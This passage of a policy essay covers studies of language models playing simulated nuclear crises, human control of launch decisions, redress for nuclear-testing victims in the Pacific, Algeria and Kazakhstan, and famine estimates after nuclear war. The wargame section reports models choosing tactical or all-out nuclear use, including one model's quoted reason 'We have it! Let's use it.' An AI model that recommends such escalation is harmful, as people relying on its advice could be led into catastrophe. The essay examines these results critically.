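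In the proposal's favour, states have sabotaged each other's dangerous projects without starting a war. The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The threat of sabotage seems much more useful as a reason for the powers to negotiate limits they can check than as a permanent substitute for those limits. Sabotage would also endanger any third country that hosted a rival's data centre.

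### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have tested how language models behave in military crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations over 14 turns, with a single model playing all eight. They ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three starting situations. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Among the models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 used them most often, in 0.21% of actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training used them in about 7% of actions, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

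Even a rate of 0.21% meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per GPT-3.5 simulation, because each simulation contained hundreds of actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security specialists, working in 48 teams, with language models playing the same game. The models played 80 simulated games for each configuration of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Players advised the US president in a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions over two moves. None of the actions was nuclear, so the experiment doesn't measure how often players would use nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates statistically indistinguishable from the experts', compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing every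 adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the models' choices.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports much higher rates of nuclear use. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, came from a rule that sometimes escalated a move at random to represent an accident.

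No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Time pressure seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single questions instead of having them play games. In 76 of their scenarios, a named nuclear-armed state had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

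| Study | Models | Games or questions | Options | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 150 games | 27 | 0–0.21% of actions; about 7% for a model without safety training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per configuration, plus 48 human teams | 21 | No nuclear option |
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | 30 | Tactical use in 95% of games |
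| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 | 76 escalation scenarios, in many versions | 5 | At most 1.9% of answers |

### Why a game does not measure what a state would do

GPT-5.2's results differed greatly between the two 2026 experiments, partly because results were measured per game in one and per answer in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 26% of games of that length. That is still far below GPT-5.2's 64%, so differences in experimental design probably explain much of the remaining gap.

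Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more if the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear combat also destroyed forces on both sides, but territory decided the winner. A model that used nuclear weapons may simply have found a winning strategy, whereas a real president who won this way would have to govern a country damaged by nuclear war.

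In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found further signs that the rules matter. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run just a few times, so the results are only suggestive. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu. Others, including Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion than about backing down.

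There are more basic reasons not to treat these results as forecasts. Unlike leaders, a model has no family in the target area and no voters to face. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, though he adds that the human record may owe something to luck. A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

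The experiments are more informative about whether a model would be a reliable adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model whose recommendation on nuclear threats can change when someone repeats the question is a poor adviser, however aggressive it is on average.

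Models could still be useful to planners who don't treat the models' answers as predictions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that AI's most stabilising role may be to help leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of control. Running many varied simulations could reveal a dangerous sequence of moves that a small group of officials had missed. But the planners would need to vary the goals and rules too, or they might assume that a pattern produced by the game's design also holds in the real world.

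### What human control would have to mean

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani point out that nobody has settled what counts as control or oversight. The narrowest reading is that a person must give the order. This would rule out a machine launching weapons by itself, which is worth doing, but a person could still order a launch by mistake because of a machine's output.

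A human check reduces the risk from false AI warnings only if the person can catch the AI's errors. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that AI wrongly reports an attack in 1% of crises. An officer who has three minutes and sees only the AI's summary might catch one error in ten, which lowers the rate of uncorrected errors to 0.9%. An officer with separate evidence and more time might catch nine in ten, which lowers it to 0.1%. A government could truthfully describe both arrangements as human control.

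Petrov's case suggests what the better arrangement would need:

- Evidence that does not pass through the same AI. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with the ground radars.
- Time to make the comparison, which in practice means forces that can survive an attack, so that nobody has to launch on a warning alone.
- The authority to say no. An officer who expects punishment for rejecting a correct warning will reject very few.
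- Tests with planted errors, to measure how often the people in the chain actually notice them.

Without these conditions, approval can become a formality. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who must absorb too much information may carry out an AI's proposals "with minimal deliberation". AI can also influence the decision earlier, when staff prepare the options, by leaving out a plan the president might have chosen.

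Governments also have a motive to weaken human control. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when they rely on an automated system, because a person then has less room to back down. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the final step to officers in a bunker.

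Even perfect human control over launches would not keep submarines hidden, expose fake videos or protect data centres from sabotage. Wan considers AI in command systems important but thinks the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces is arguably more worrying. Human control doesn't guarantee restraint, since a leader with good information and plenty of time could still choose to start a nuclear war.

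### The position of a non-nuclear state

A country without nuclear weapons has no role in any of these chains of command. Some American allies can discuss policy in private. Germany, for example, sits in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, though it couldn't stop an American president from launching a missile. Kenya and Indonesia lack even that access. Wan notes that the existing forums for strategic dialogue centre on the traditional powers and leave little room for non-nuclear states.

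A country without nuclear weapons also can't check whether nuclear-armed states keep a promise of human control. Under the NPT, international inspectors can visit its reactors and measure its uranium, but they don't examine the command systems of nuclear-armed states. Even if they did, the evidence would be hard to interpret. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show whether the officer inside has independent information or can only approve a computer's recommendation, and a software update could change that overnight. Rival nuclear powers have much the same difficulty, despite their large intelligence services.

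Countries without nuclear weapons could also suffer if an officer in another hemisphere trusted a false alarm and a nuclear war followed. Smoke from the burning cities could ruin their harvests even if neither side had targeted them. A non-nuclear government can ask the nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and report how their officers perform in tests with planted errors, but at present it would have to take their word for the results.

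## What nuclear testing did and what redress followed

Eight states have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices in tests since 1945, often in colonies or remote provinces whose inhabitants had no say. Several non-nuclear countries have learned from this how nuclear-armed states treat outsiders harmed by their weapons. Testing is the best-documented case of a catastrophic technology harming people who did not control it, and the governments responsible have had decades to make amends.

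### Where the tests took place

| Place | Tester and years | Tests | Who governed it then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | United States, 1946–58 | 67 | United States, from 1947 as a UN trust territory |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | Soviet Union, 1949–89 | about 456 | Soviet Union |
| Australia | Britain, 1952–57 | 12 | Australia |
| Kiritimati and Malden, Kiribati | Britain, 1957–58; United States, 1962 | 33 | Britain |
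| Algeria | France, 1960–66 | 17 | France until July 1962, then Algeria |
| French Polynesia | France, 1966–96 | 193 | France |

The counts for Kazakhstan and Kiribati are from the United Nations' *Report of the Co-Chairs of the informal working group on victim assistance* (2025), which those two countries prepared for the members of the TPNW. The French counts are from Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie*.

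Some governments agreed to the tests, but that did not mean the people nearby had agreed. HeadTopics' *UK opens inquiry into nuclear test veterans after decades of denial* reports that Australia's government supported the British programme, while Aboriginal people near the desert sites went unprotected. Algeria became independent in 1962 under accords that let France keep its Saharan sites for several years, and 11 of France's 17 tests there took place after independence. French Polynesia had no such choice, and a 2019 French law acknowledges that its contribution to France's nuclear deterrent was not voluntary, according to Europe 1's *Le Parlement adopte le projet de réforme de la Polynésie*.

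The six places in the table account for fewer than 800 tests. The United States carried out 928 in Nevada, the Soviet Union about 130 on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and China all 45 of its tests in Xinjiang. Fallout from Nevada drifted over farms in Utah, and the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated in 1999 that it would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers in the United States. Testing states also exposed their own troops. An account of the North harming the South therefore leaves out many of the victims. But test counts understate the scale of testing in the Pacific. The hundred or so devices exploded above ground in Nevada had a combined yield of about one megaton, compared with about 108 megatons in the Marshall Islands.

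### How many people the tests harmed

Estimates of harm usually start from radiation dose, measured in sieverts. People receive two or three millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in Polynesia* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) recalculated the doses from French tests using declassified military records and computer simulations of how the fallout drifted. It concluded that the official 2006 estimates understated the highest public doses for key tests by a factor of two to ten. About 110,000 people, some 90% of the population, could have received more than one millisievert in a year, which was the French threshold for compensation. The French atomic energy commission has defended its own method.

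Passing the threshold does not mean that someone will become ill. If each of the 110,000 people had received five millisieverts, a figure chosen for illustration, their combined dose would be 550 person-sieverts. At the commonly used risk of 5% per sievert, about 28 of them would die of a cancer caused by the tests. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* also suggested a small effect, attributing roughly 2% of thyroid cancer cases in French Polynesia to fallout. Tahiti Infos' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Arbelot pour faciliter l'indemnisation des victimes* (2026) quoted a Polynesian member of parliament as saying that nearly 15,000 people who had lived there between 1966 and 1975 had a disease that radiation can cause, but that number includes everyone who would have become ill anyway.

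Averages can also obscure severe local harm. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout would cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 Marshallese alive during the tests, in addition to about 10,600 from other causes. But among the 82 people who were on Rongelap and Ailinginae atolls during the worst test, they attributed more than half of the expected cancers to fallout.

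Global estimates of deaths from nuclear testing multiply a tiny dose per person by an enormous population. In 1993 the UN's scientific committee on radiation put the total dose from atmospheric testing at about 30 million person-sieverts. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that implies 1.5 million deaths. Most of the dose comes from carbon-14, which people will absorb for thousands of years, so most of these deaths would be among people not yet born. In January 2026 the charity Norwegian People's Aid gave a higher estimate of at least four million premature deaths, partly because it included heart disease and stroke. All such estimates assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Regulators accept this assumption as a sensible precaution, but nobody can check it by counting deaths, because the extra deaths would be undetectable among billions of others.

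### The Marshall Islands settlement

The United States administered the Marshall Islands under a UN agreement that required it to protect the inhabitants' health and land. Its largest test there, Bravo, took place at Bikini on 1 March 1954 and yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout fell on inhabited atolls to the east. American forces evacuated Rongelap about two days later and returned its people in 1957, but the islanders left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it was safe. The navy had moved Bikini's people out in 1946. They began to go home around 1970, after American officials declared the atoll fit to live on, but had to leave again in 1978, when tests found too much radioactive caesium in their bodies.

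Islanders had begun suing the United States for billions of dollars by the early 1980s. The two governments settled those claims in the agreement that made the Marshall Islands independent in 1986. Under its Section 177, the United States paid $150 million into a fund, and the Marshallese government accepted this as full settlement of all claims, "past, present and future". The agreement expected the fund to pay out $270 million over 15 years:

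| Use | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| People of Bikini | 75 |
| People of Enewetak | 48.75 |
| People of Rongelap | 37.5 |
| People of Utrik | 22.5 |
| Health care, medical surveillance and radiation monitoring | 33 |
| Running a Nuclear Claims Tribunal | 7.5 |
| Paying the tribunal's awards | 45.75 |
| Total | 270 |

These payments came to $18 million a year, so the fund would have had to earn 12% a year on its original $150 million to make them without spending its capital. The stock market crashed a year after the fund began.

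Personal injury claimants had to have been in the Marshall Islands during the testing years and to have a disease on the tribunal's list, which grew to about 36 conditions. The tribunal sensibly did not require them to prove that the tests had caused their disease. Awards ranged from $12,500 to $125,000 and eventually totalled more than $90 million, of which the tribunal paid roughly three-quarters.

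The tribunal awarded far more for land. In 2001 it awarded the people of Bikini $563 million for the lost use of their atoll, the cost of restoring it, and their hardship. In 2007 it awarded the people of Rongelap just over $1 billion. It based clean-up costs on the US Environmental Protection Agency's strict standard for contaminated sites in the United States. With awards to Enewetak and Utrik, the total for land and personal injury came to roughly $2.3 billion, about 50 times the sum set aside to pay it. Bikini and Enewetak received less than $4 million between them for their land claims, and Rongelap and Utrik received nothing.

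The settlement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask the US Congress for more compensation if newly discovered injuries made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Its government did so in 2000, citing declassified records which showed that fallout had spread further than it had known in 1986. The Bush administration concluded in January 2005 that the request did not meet the settlement's conditions, and Congress, which had no obligation to pay, did not grant it. The people of Bikini then sued, but the courts held that the settlement barred their claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

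The United States considers the matter closed and cites the more than $600 million it has spent on help related to the tests. A renewed agreement that Congress approved in March 2024 provides about $2.3 billion over 20 years. Most of that is ordinary budget support, and the total matches the tribunal's awards only by coincidence. The agreement includes $700 million for a trust fund that Marshallese negotiators sought largely because of the tests, but the United States does not call this money compensation.

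### Proof and records in France and Britain

A doctor cannot tell whether fallout caused a particular tumour, so a compensation law decides whether the patient or the state bears the burden of that uncertainty.

France's Morin law of 2010 set three criteria for claimants: presence in a listed place, presence during a listed period, and a listed disease. But the compensation committee could reject someone who met all three by showing that the tests had exposed them to less than one millisievert of radiation a year, which is why the argument about Polynesian doses mattered. Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* reports that in 2025 the committee recognised 230 victims and accepted only 45% of the claims it examined that met the three criteria.

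On 1 December 2026 the French parliament removed the dose test, by 203 votes to none with 99 abstentions. The state will no longer be able to dispute the exposure of anyone who meets the conditions. Relatives will be able to claim for their own losses, and people the committee rejected will have six years to reapply. In French Polynesia, claimants relying on the period up to 1974 must have spent at least six months there. Senators added this rule partly to keep out tourists, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le Sénat adopte à l'unanimité la proposition de loi Arbelot* (2026), but it may also exclude soldiers who came for a single series of tests. Algérie360's *Essais nucléaires au Sahara* reports that the Saharan sites have no minimum stay, but that Algerians who are refused must still go to a French court. The law had not yet been promulgated when these accounts appeared.

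The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, objected that France would compensate people for risks they had never faced. She is probably right, and the calculation above suggests that such people could be the majority. But under a strict test of proof, France would refuse nearly everyone, including people the tests did make ill. Vautrin called a cost of €2.3 billion a minimum in Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires* (2026), while the bill's sponsors called the same figure a maximum, spread over 15 to 20 years. Neither estimate covers the land, and during the first debate in January, the Green deputy Dominique Voynet complained that the bill dealt with bodies but ignored places that remain contaminated.

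Britain has no dedicated compensation scheme for its nuclear test veterans. About 1,000 of them lost a case in the Supreme Court in 2012, partly because they could not link their illnesses to radiation and too much time had passed. The Week's *Last hopes for justice for UK's nuclear test veterans* reports that a 2003 study for the Ministry of Defence found overall cancer rates similar to the general population's and only a slight increase in leukaemia. Veterans say the ministry withheld blood and urine results that might have helped them, which the ministry denies. But WPXI's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry* reports that the former defence minister Tobias Ellwood said in September 2026 that he had "inadvertently misled" parliament in 2018 about whether information on such tests existed.

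In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who led the inquiry into the Hillsborough football stadium disaster. 10 Downing Street's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* says that veterans will help shape the panel's terms of reference and that the government must act on its recommendations. The panel has no statutory basis, which should make it faster but leaves it dependent on officials' cooperation. A bill still before parliament would give officials a duty of candour towards the panel. An interim report is due by October 2027. Speed matters because the surviving veterans' average age is 88, according to the campaigner Alan Owen in The Straits Times' *UK government launches probe into decades-long nuclear tests*. Downing Street's announcement describes the panel's subject as the effects on veterans and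 their families, and does not mention the people who lived on Kiritimati or near the Australian sites.

### Who must help under the TPNW

National schemes depend on the tester's goodwill. The TPNW tries to secure help without it, through two articles that divide up the work:

1. Under Article 6, a member state must help victims under its jurisdiction, with medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, and social and economic inclusion.
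2. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated areas under its jurisdiction or control.
3. Under Article 7, it has a right to seek and receive help from other members, where feasible.
4. Members "in a position to do so" must give affected members technical, material and financial help, and must assist victims.
5. A member that has itself used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to provide adequate assistance to affected members.

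Suppose an islander on Kiritimati develops leukaemia. Kiribati has to arrange treatment, even though Britain and the United States carried out the tests. Kiribati may ask Austria or Ireland to pay for a specialist, and they must help if they are in a position to. Britain and the United States would have a special responsibility to help if they joined the treaty, but no state that has tested nuclear weapons belongs to it, so that responsibility currently binds nobody.

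The case for putting the main duty on affected states is mostly practical, though the arrangement looks unfair. The affected state runs the hospitals, controls access to the land and already owes its people health care under human rights law. Treaties on landmines and cluster munitions divide the duties in a similar way. A treaty cannot bind states that stay outside it, so putting the main duty on testers would have left victims waiting for them to join. Article 6 also leaves other states' existing obligations intact, so an affected country can accept help without giving up a claim against the tester. The Marshall Islands had to give up its claim in 1986. *Designing a Trust Fund to Maximize the Humanitarian Impact of the TPNW* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls the result a framework of "shared responsibility".

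But an affected country takes on a legal duty the day it joins, while each possible donor can decide whether it is in a position to help. Marshallese governments have given this burden as a reason for staying out of the treaty. In *Defining Success at the First Review Conference*, Brown (2026) argues that members still had not agreed on what the two articles require or who pays for what. She warns that they might measure success by reports and meetings instead of improvements in people's lives.

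### The matching programme and the postponed fund

Members have discussed a trust fund since 2022, and in 2025 they set a goal of creating one, "if feasible", at their first review conference. That conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 without creating the fund. Members instead agreed on a voluntary programme that the UN's disarmament office will run and a committee to prepare the fund.

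Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires* describes how the programme should work. Governments, international organisations, associations and affected communities can register what they need, such as cancer equipment or a survey of contaminated soil. Governments and charities can register what they offer, and the UN office puts the two sides in touch. The programme has no common fund or scale of compensation and depends on whatever resources are available, so a community that nobody offers to help will get nothing. Letting communities state their needs directly may still be useful, because some governments will never ask on their behalf.

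The members next meet in November 2028, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. The delay may not be a mistake. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026) had suggested three options, one of which was similar: gather data on needs and donors first, then agree on a fund at the 2028 meeting. The evidence on needs is thin. Kiribati's contribution to the 2025 report, for example, included an informal survey of 20 people. But the 2025 report also argued that the need was clear enough to start a fund without waiting for a worldwide assessment, and that the fund could pay for such studies.

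Members disagree about who may contribute to the fund. Affected communities want it to accept money from anyone. The Harvard clinic agrees, provided that donations do not conflict with the treaty's purpose, and adds that an open fund might encourage outside states to join. Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation explained the opposing worry in The Astana Times' *Disarmament Experts Outline Path to Real Nuclear Justice at Vienna Roundtable*. Swiss money would probably be welcome, but money from a military ally of a nuclear-armed state could look like an attempt to buy influence. The communities have the better argument, since members could accept a donor's money without giving it a vote. Few members are rich, and some are wary of any new financial commitment, even a voluntary one.

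They also disagree about who should decide on grants. Some governments want to keep control, while communities ask for a place in the governing body. The Harvard clinic proposes a compromise in which states vote and representatives of communities and charities sit on the same committee as advisers. Mukhatzhanova added that members had not agreed on how to monitor whether the help worked.

The amount of money available may be a bigger problem than any of these. The Arms Trade Treaty's fund, one of the models that Atwood and Delaflora Cassol examine, limits grants to $100,000 and one year, which would pay for training some doctors. The award to Bikini alone was more than 5,000 times that limit.

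WPXI reported that Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, suggested the conference had already influenced nuclear-armed states, citing the British inquiry and the French law. The timing may have helped, but domestic pressure explains most of both. British veterans had been campaigning since the 1980s, and the French bill had passed its first vote in January.

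### What a redress scheme needs

Medical and dose records have to be preserved outside the tester's control. Communities in the Pacific and Central Asia told the co-chairs of the TPNW working group that testing states had kept most of their medical studies classified, which in some cases hindered treatment. A scheme set up before an accident could require the operator to send dose readings and blood results to a foreign hospital or an international body as they came in. Reconstructing doses fifty years later, as Philippe and colleagues had to, is slower and leaves more room for dispute.

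Good records also make it possible to base compensation on the probability that radiation caused an illness. Britain's nuclear industry has a scheme for its workers that pays part of the full sum when there is at least a 20% chance that radiation caused a cancer, and all of it from 50%. The scheme can estimate that chance because the workers wore dose meters. For islanders who had none, the only practical way to decide who qualifies is a list of places, dates and diseases, and whoever draws it up should admit that some of the money will go to people whom the nuclear tests did not harm.

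The assessor should be independent of the government that pays, as the Marshallese tribunal was. But that independence did little for Bikini, because the tribunal could set awards but could not make anyone pay them. Funding also has to cover whatever is awarded. The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 covered people downwind of the Nevada tests, test-site workers and uranium miners, but around 2000 the money ran short and officials sent successful claimants letters promising to pay later. Congress then made the funding automatic, but it still depended on the Act, which lapsed in June 2024. The programme had paid about $2.6 billion by then, and Congress revived and enlarged it a year later.

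Affected people need enough power to change a redress scheme when it goes wrong. In 1992, Kazakhstan passed a law to support survivors of the Semipalatinsk tests, which its government says affected 1.5 million citizens. Alisher Khassengaliyev of the Steppe Organization for Peace, a Kazakh group, told the Vienna roundtable that the law's eligibility rules are outdated and that officials consult survivors but barely let them shape policy. His group has had to draft its own amendments. Giving survivors a few voting seats and setting a fixed date to review the rules would cost very little compared with the payments themselves.

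## Estimating who would go hungry after a nuclear war

Researchers can estimate the harm from nuclear tests using old dose readings and medical records, but estimates of how many people would starve after a nuclear war have to come from models. The best-known estimates are from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. It found that more than two billion people could starve to death after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Many of these deaths would be in countries that no bomb had hit.

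Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces this research to the early 1980s, when scientists calculated that a nuclear winter could bring freezing temperatures even in summer. Later studies predicted less extreme cold, but hunger remained a serious danger. *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, part of an international study in the 1980s, examined 15 countries with about 63% of the world's population and concluded that food problems could be the largest single cause of death.

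### From burning cities to food shortages

To estimate hunger in a country far from the fighting, researchers work through a chain of models:

1. **Targets.** They choose how many weapons explode, how powerful the weapons are and where they land. A city contains far more material to burn than the fields around a missile silo.
2. **Fires.** They estimate how much of each city burns, and whether the fires merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides.
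3. **Soot.** They estimate how high the smoke rises. Rain removes most smoke from the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, within about a week. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world.
4. **Climate.** A climate model calculates how much the soot dims the sun, cools the surface and reduces rainfall.
5. **Harvests.** Crop and fishery models turn those changes into lost food.
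6. **Diets.** Assumptions about trade, livestock and waste determine how many calories are left for each person in each country.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, points out that uncertainty accumulates along this chain. Even an excellent crop model will give the wrong answer if the soot estimate is wrong.

### What the 2022 study assumed and found

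Xia and her colleagues modelled six amounts of soot in the stratosphere. The five smaller amounts would come from wars between India and Pakistan. The largest would come from a war in which bombs hit the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of year two |
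|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

In the climate model, the average temperature over farmland fell by up to 1.5°C with the least soot and 14.8°C with the most, and the cooling lasted more than ten years. The crop model covered maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. Worldwide, calories from these crops fell by 7% over the first five years in the smallest war, by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% three to four years after the largest war. Even a 7% fall would be the largest since UN records began in 1961.

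Fish could not make up for the lost farm output, because the world's farms produce about 24 times as much food as its wild fisheries, measured by dry weight. The National Academies cite a separate estimate that the largest war would reduce the marine catch by 30%, and eventually by 70% if hungry countries fished already depleted seas more heavily.

To turn smaller harvests into a number of hungry people, Xia and her colleagues made several assumptions:

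- Every country stops exporting food, so each has to live on what it produces.
- People eat all the stored food in the first year, so the study measures hunger in the second.
- People eat half of the grain that normally feeds animals, and the animals get the rest. The study also tried keeping livestock as usual and giving up livestock after the first year, but this compromise left the fewest people hungry.
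- Households go on wasting about 20% of their food. If people ate all of it, the number without food after the largest war would fall from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion.
- Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and everyone else gets nothing.

The rationing rule converts a shortage of calories into a number of people, but it doesn't predict what governments would do. If a country shared its food equally instead, more people might survive for a while, or everyone might slowly starve.

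The study leaves out some things that would reduce hunger, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that grow without sunlight. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light, all of which would make hunger worse. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* cites later research suggesting that ultraviolet damage to crops would matter mainly in the most severe wars.

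Xia and her colleagues used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and ran each of the five larger soot scenarios only once. Other researchers have checked the smallest scenario more thoroughly. According to the National Academies, Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) used several crop models and found average global losses of 3% to 16%, depending on the crop. The larger scenarios also need to be tested with several crop models.

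The figure of two billion deaths also depends on arsenals that India and Pakistan are not known to have. Their roughly 360 warheads are too few for the 500-weapon scenario. The scenario with 37 million tonnes of soot involves only 250 weapons, but each has a yield of 100 kilotons. India claimed only about 45 kilotons for its most powerful test, in 1998. With 250 weapons of 15 kilotons each, the study's estimate is 926 million people without food. The National Academies also consider it more likely that a state would use about half its arsenal than all of it, which would be about 180 weapons for India and Pakistan combined.

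Russia and the United States have 8,100 usable warheads, enough for the largest scenario. But that scenario involves 4,400 weapons used on cities alone, whereas the largest war the National Academies propose for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads in total.

### A country that imports 40% of its food

An invented example shows how much the assumption about trade matters. Suppose a country grows 60% of its calories and imports the other 40%, and a distant nuclear war cuts its harvest by 20%.

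- If imports stop, it has 60% × 0.8 = 48% of its normal supply.
- If trade continues and every supplier also has 20% less to sell, it has (60% + 40%) × 0.8 = 80%.
- If it has two months of food in store, that adds 2/12, or about 17 percentage points, but only once.

| | First year, using the stocks | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Imports stop | 65% | 48% |
| Trade continues | 97% | 80% |

With trade, the country loses 20 points of its supply in the second year. If trade stops, it loses another 32 points, more than it loses from the bad harvests. The stocks almost cover the first year if trade continues, but they leave a large gap if it stops.

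The same example shows how the 2022 study counts hungry people. The world's average food supply is 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, and 48% of that is about 1,370. If households waste nothing and the government gives the minimum of 1,911 kilocalories to as many people as possible, 72% of the population eats and 28% gets nothing. With 80% of the normal supply, or 2,284 kilocalories, everyone can have the minimum as long as households waste less than about a sixth of the supply.

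Now take an exporter that normally grows 150% of the food it needs. Its harvest also falls by 20%, to 120% of its needs. If it bans exports, its people have more food than they did before the war, so its government would be very tempted to impose a ban. But the importer is then left with 48% of what it needs.

### How much of the hunger comes from the end of trade

Xia and her colleagues also calculated what would happen if the world shared its food equally. Everyone would have enough in the 5-million-tonne scenario without changing their habits, and in the 16-million-tonne scenario if households halved their waste. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough if nobody wasted food and people ate all the crops that normally feed animals. That war could therefore leave 2.5 billion people without food or, at least in principle, nobody, depending on how food was shared and used.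 In the largest war, there would be far too little food even if it were shared equally.

Ending trade would cause hunger even without soot. In 2010, the year of the study's food data, about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, could not have kept their usual diet on food produced in their own country. The figure for the smallest war is lower, at 255 million, because the study assumes people would then eat some of the animal feed.

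A complete end to trade is a pessimistic assumption. Several governments restricted food exports during the price crisis of 2007–08 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but most trade continued. A nuclear war could disrupt trade much more because it might destroy ports and banks and make shipping impossible to insure. Equal sharing of food is far less likely than a complete end to trade. The outcome would probably lie between the two, but the National Academies explain that current economic models can't predict where. Most are built on the assumption that markets settle into a new balance, so they are poorly suited to a sudden collapse.

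### Which countries would suffer most

The 2022 study also gives results for each nuclear-armed state. The table shows the change in each state's food supply in the second year if trade stops and farmers keep their livestock. The figures cover only the effects of soot, not the bombs' destruction of farms, roads and ports.

| Country | 16 million tonnes of soot | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
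|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −46% | −86% | −99% |
| Russia | −62% | −91% | −99% |
| China | −47% | −84% | −100% |
| France | −13% | −29% | −98% |
| United Kingdom | −30% | −72% | −89% |
| India | −5% | −22% | −67% |
| Pakistan | +16% | −20% | −85% |
| Israel | −5% | +4% | −63% |
| North Korea | −89% | −99% | −100% |
| World | −24% | −49% | −81% |

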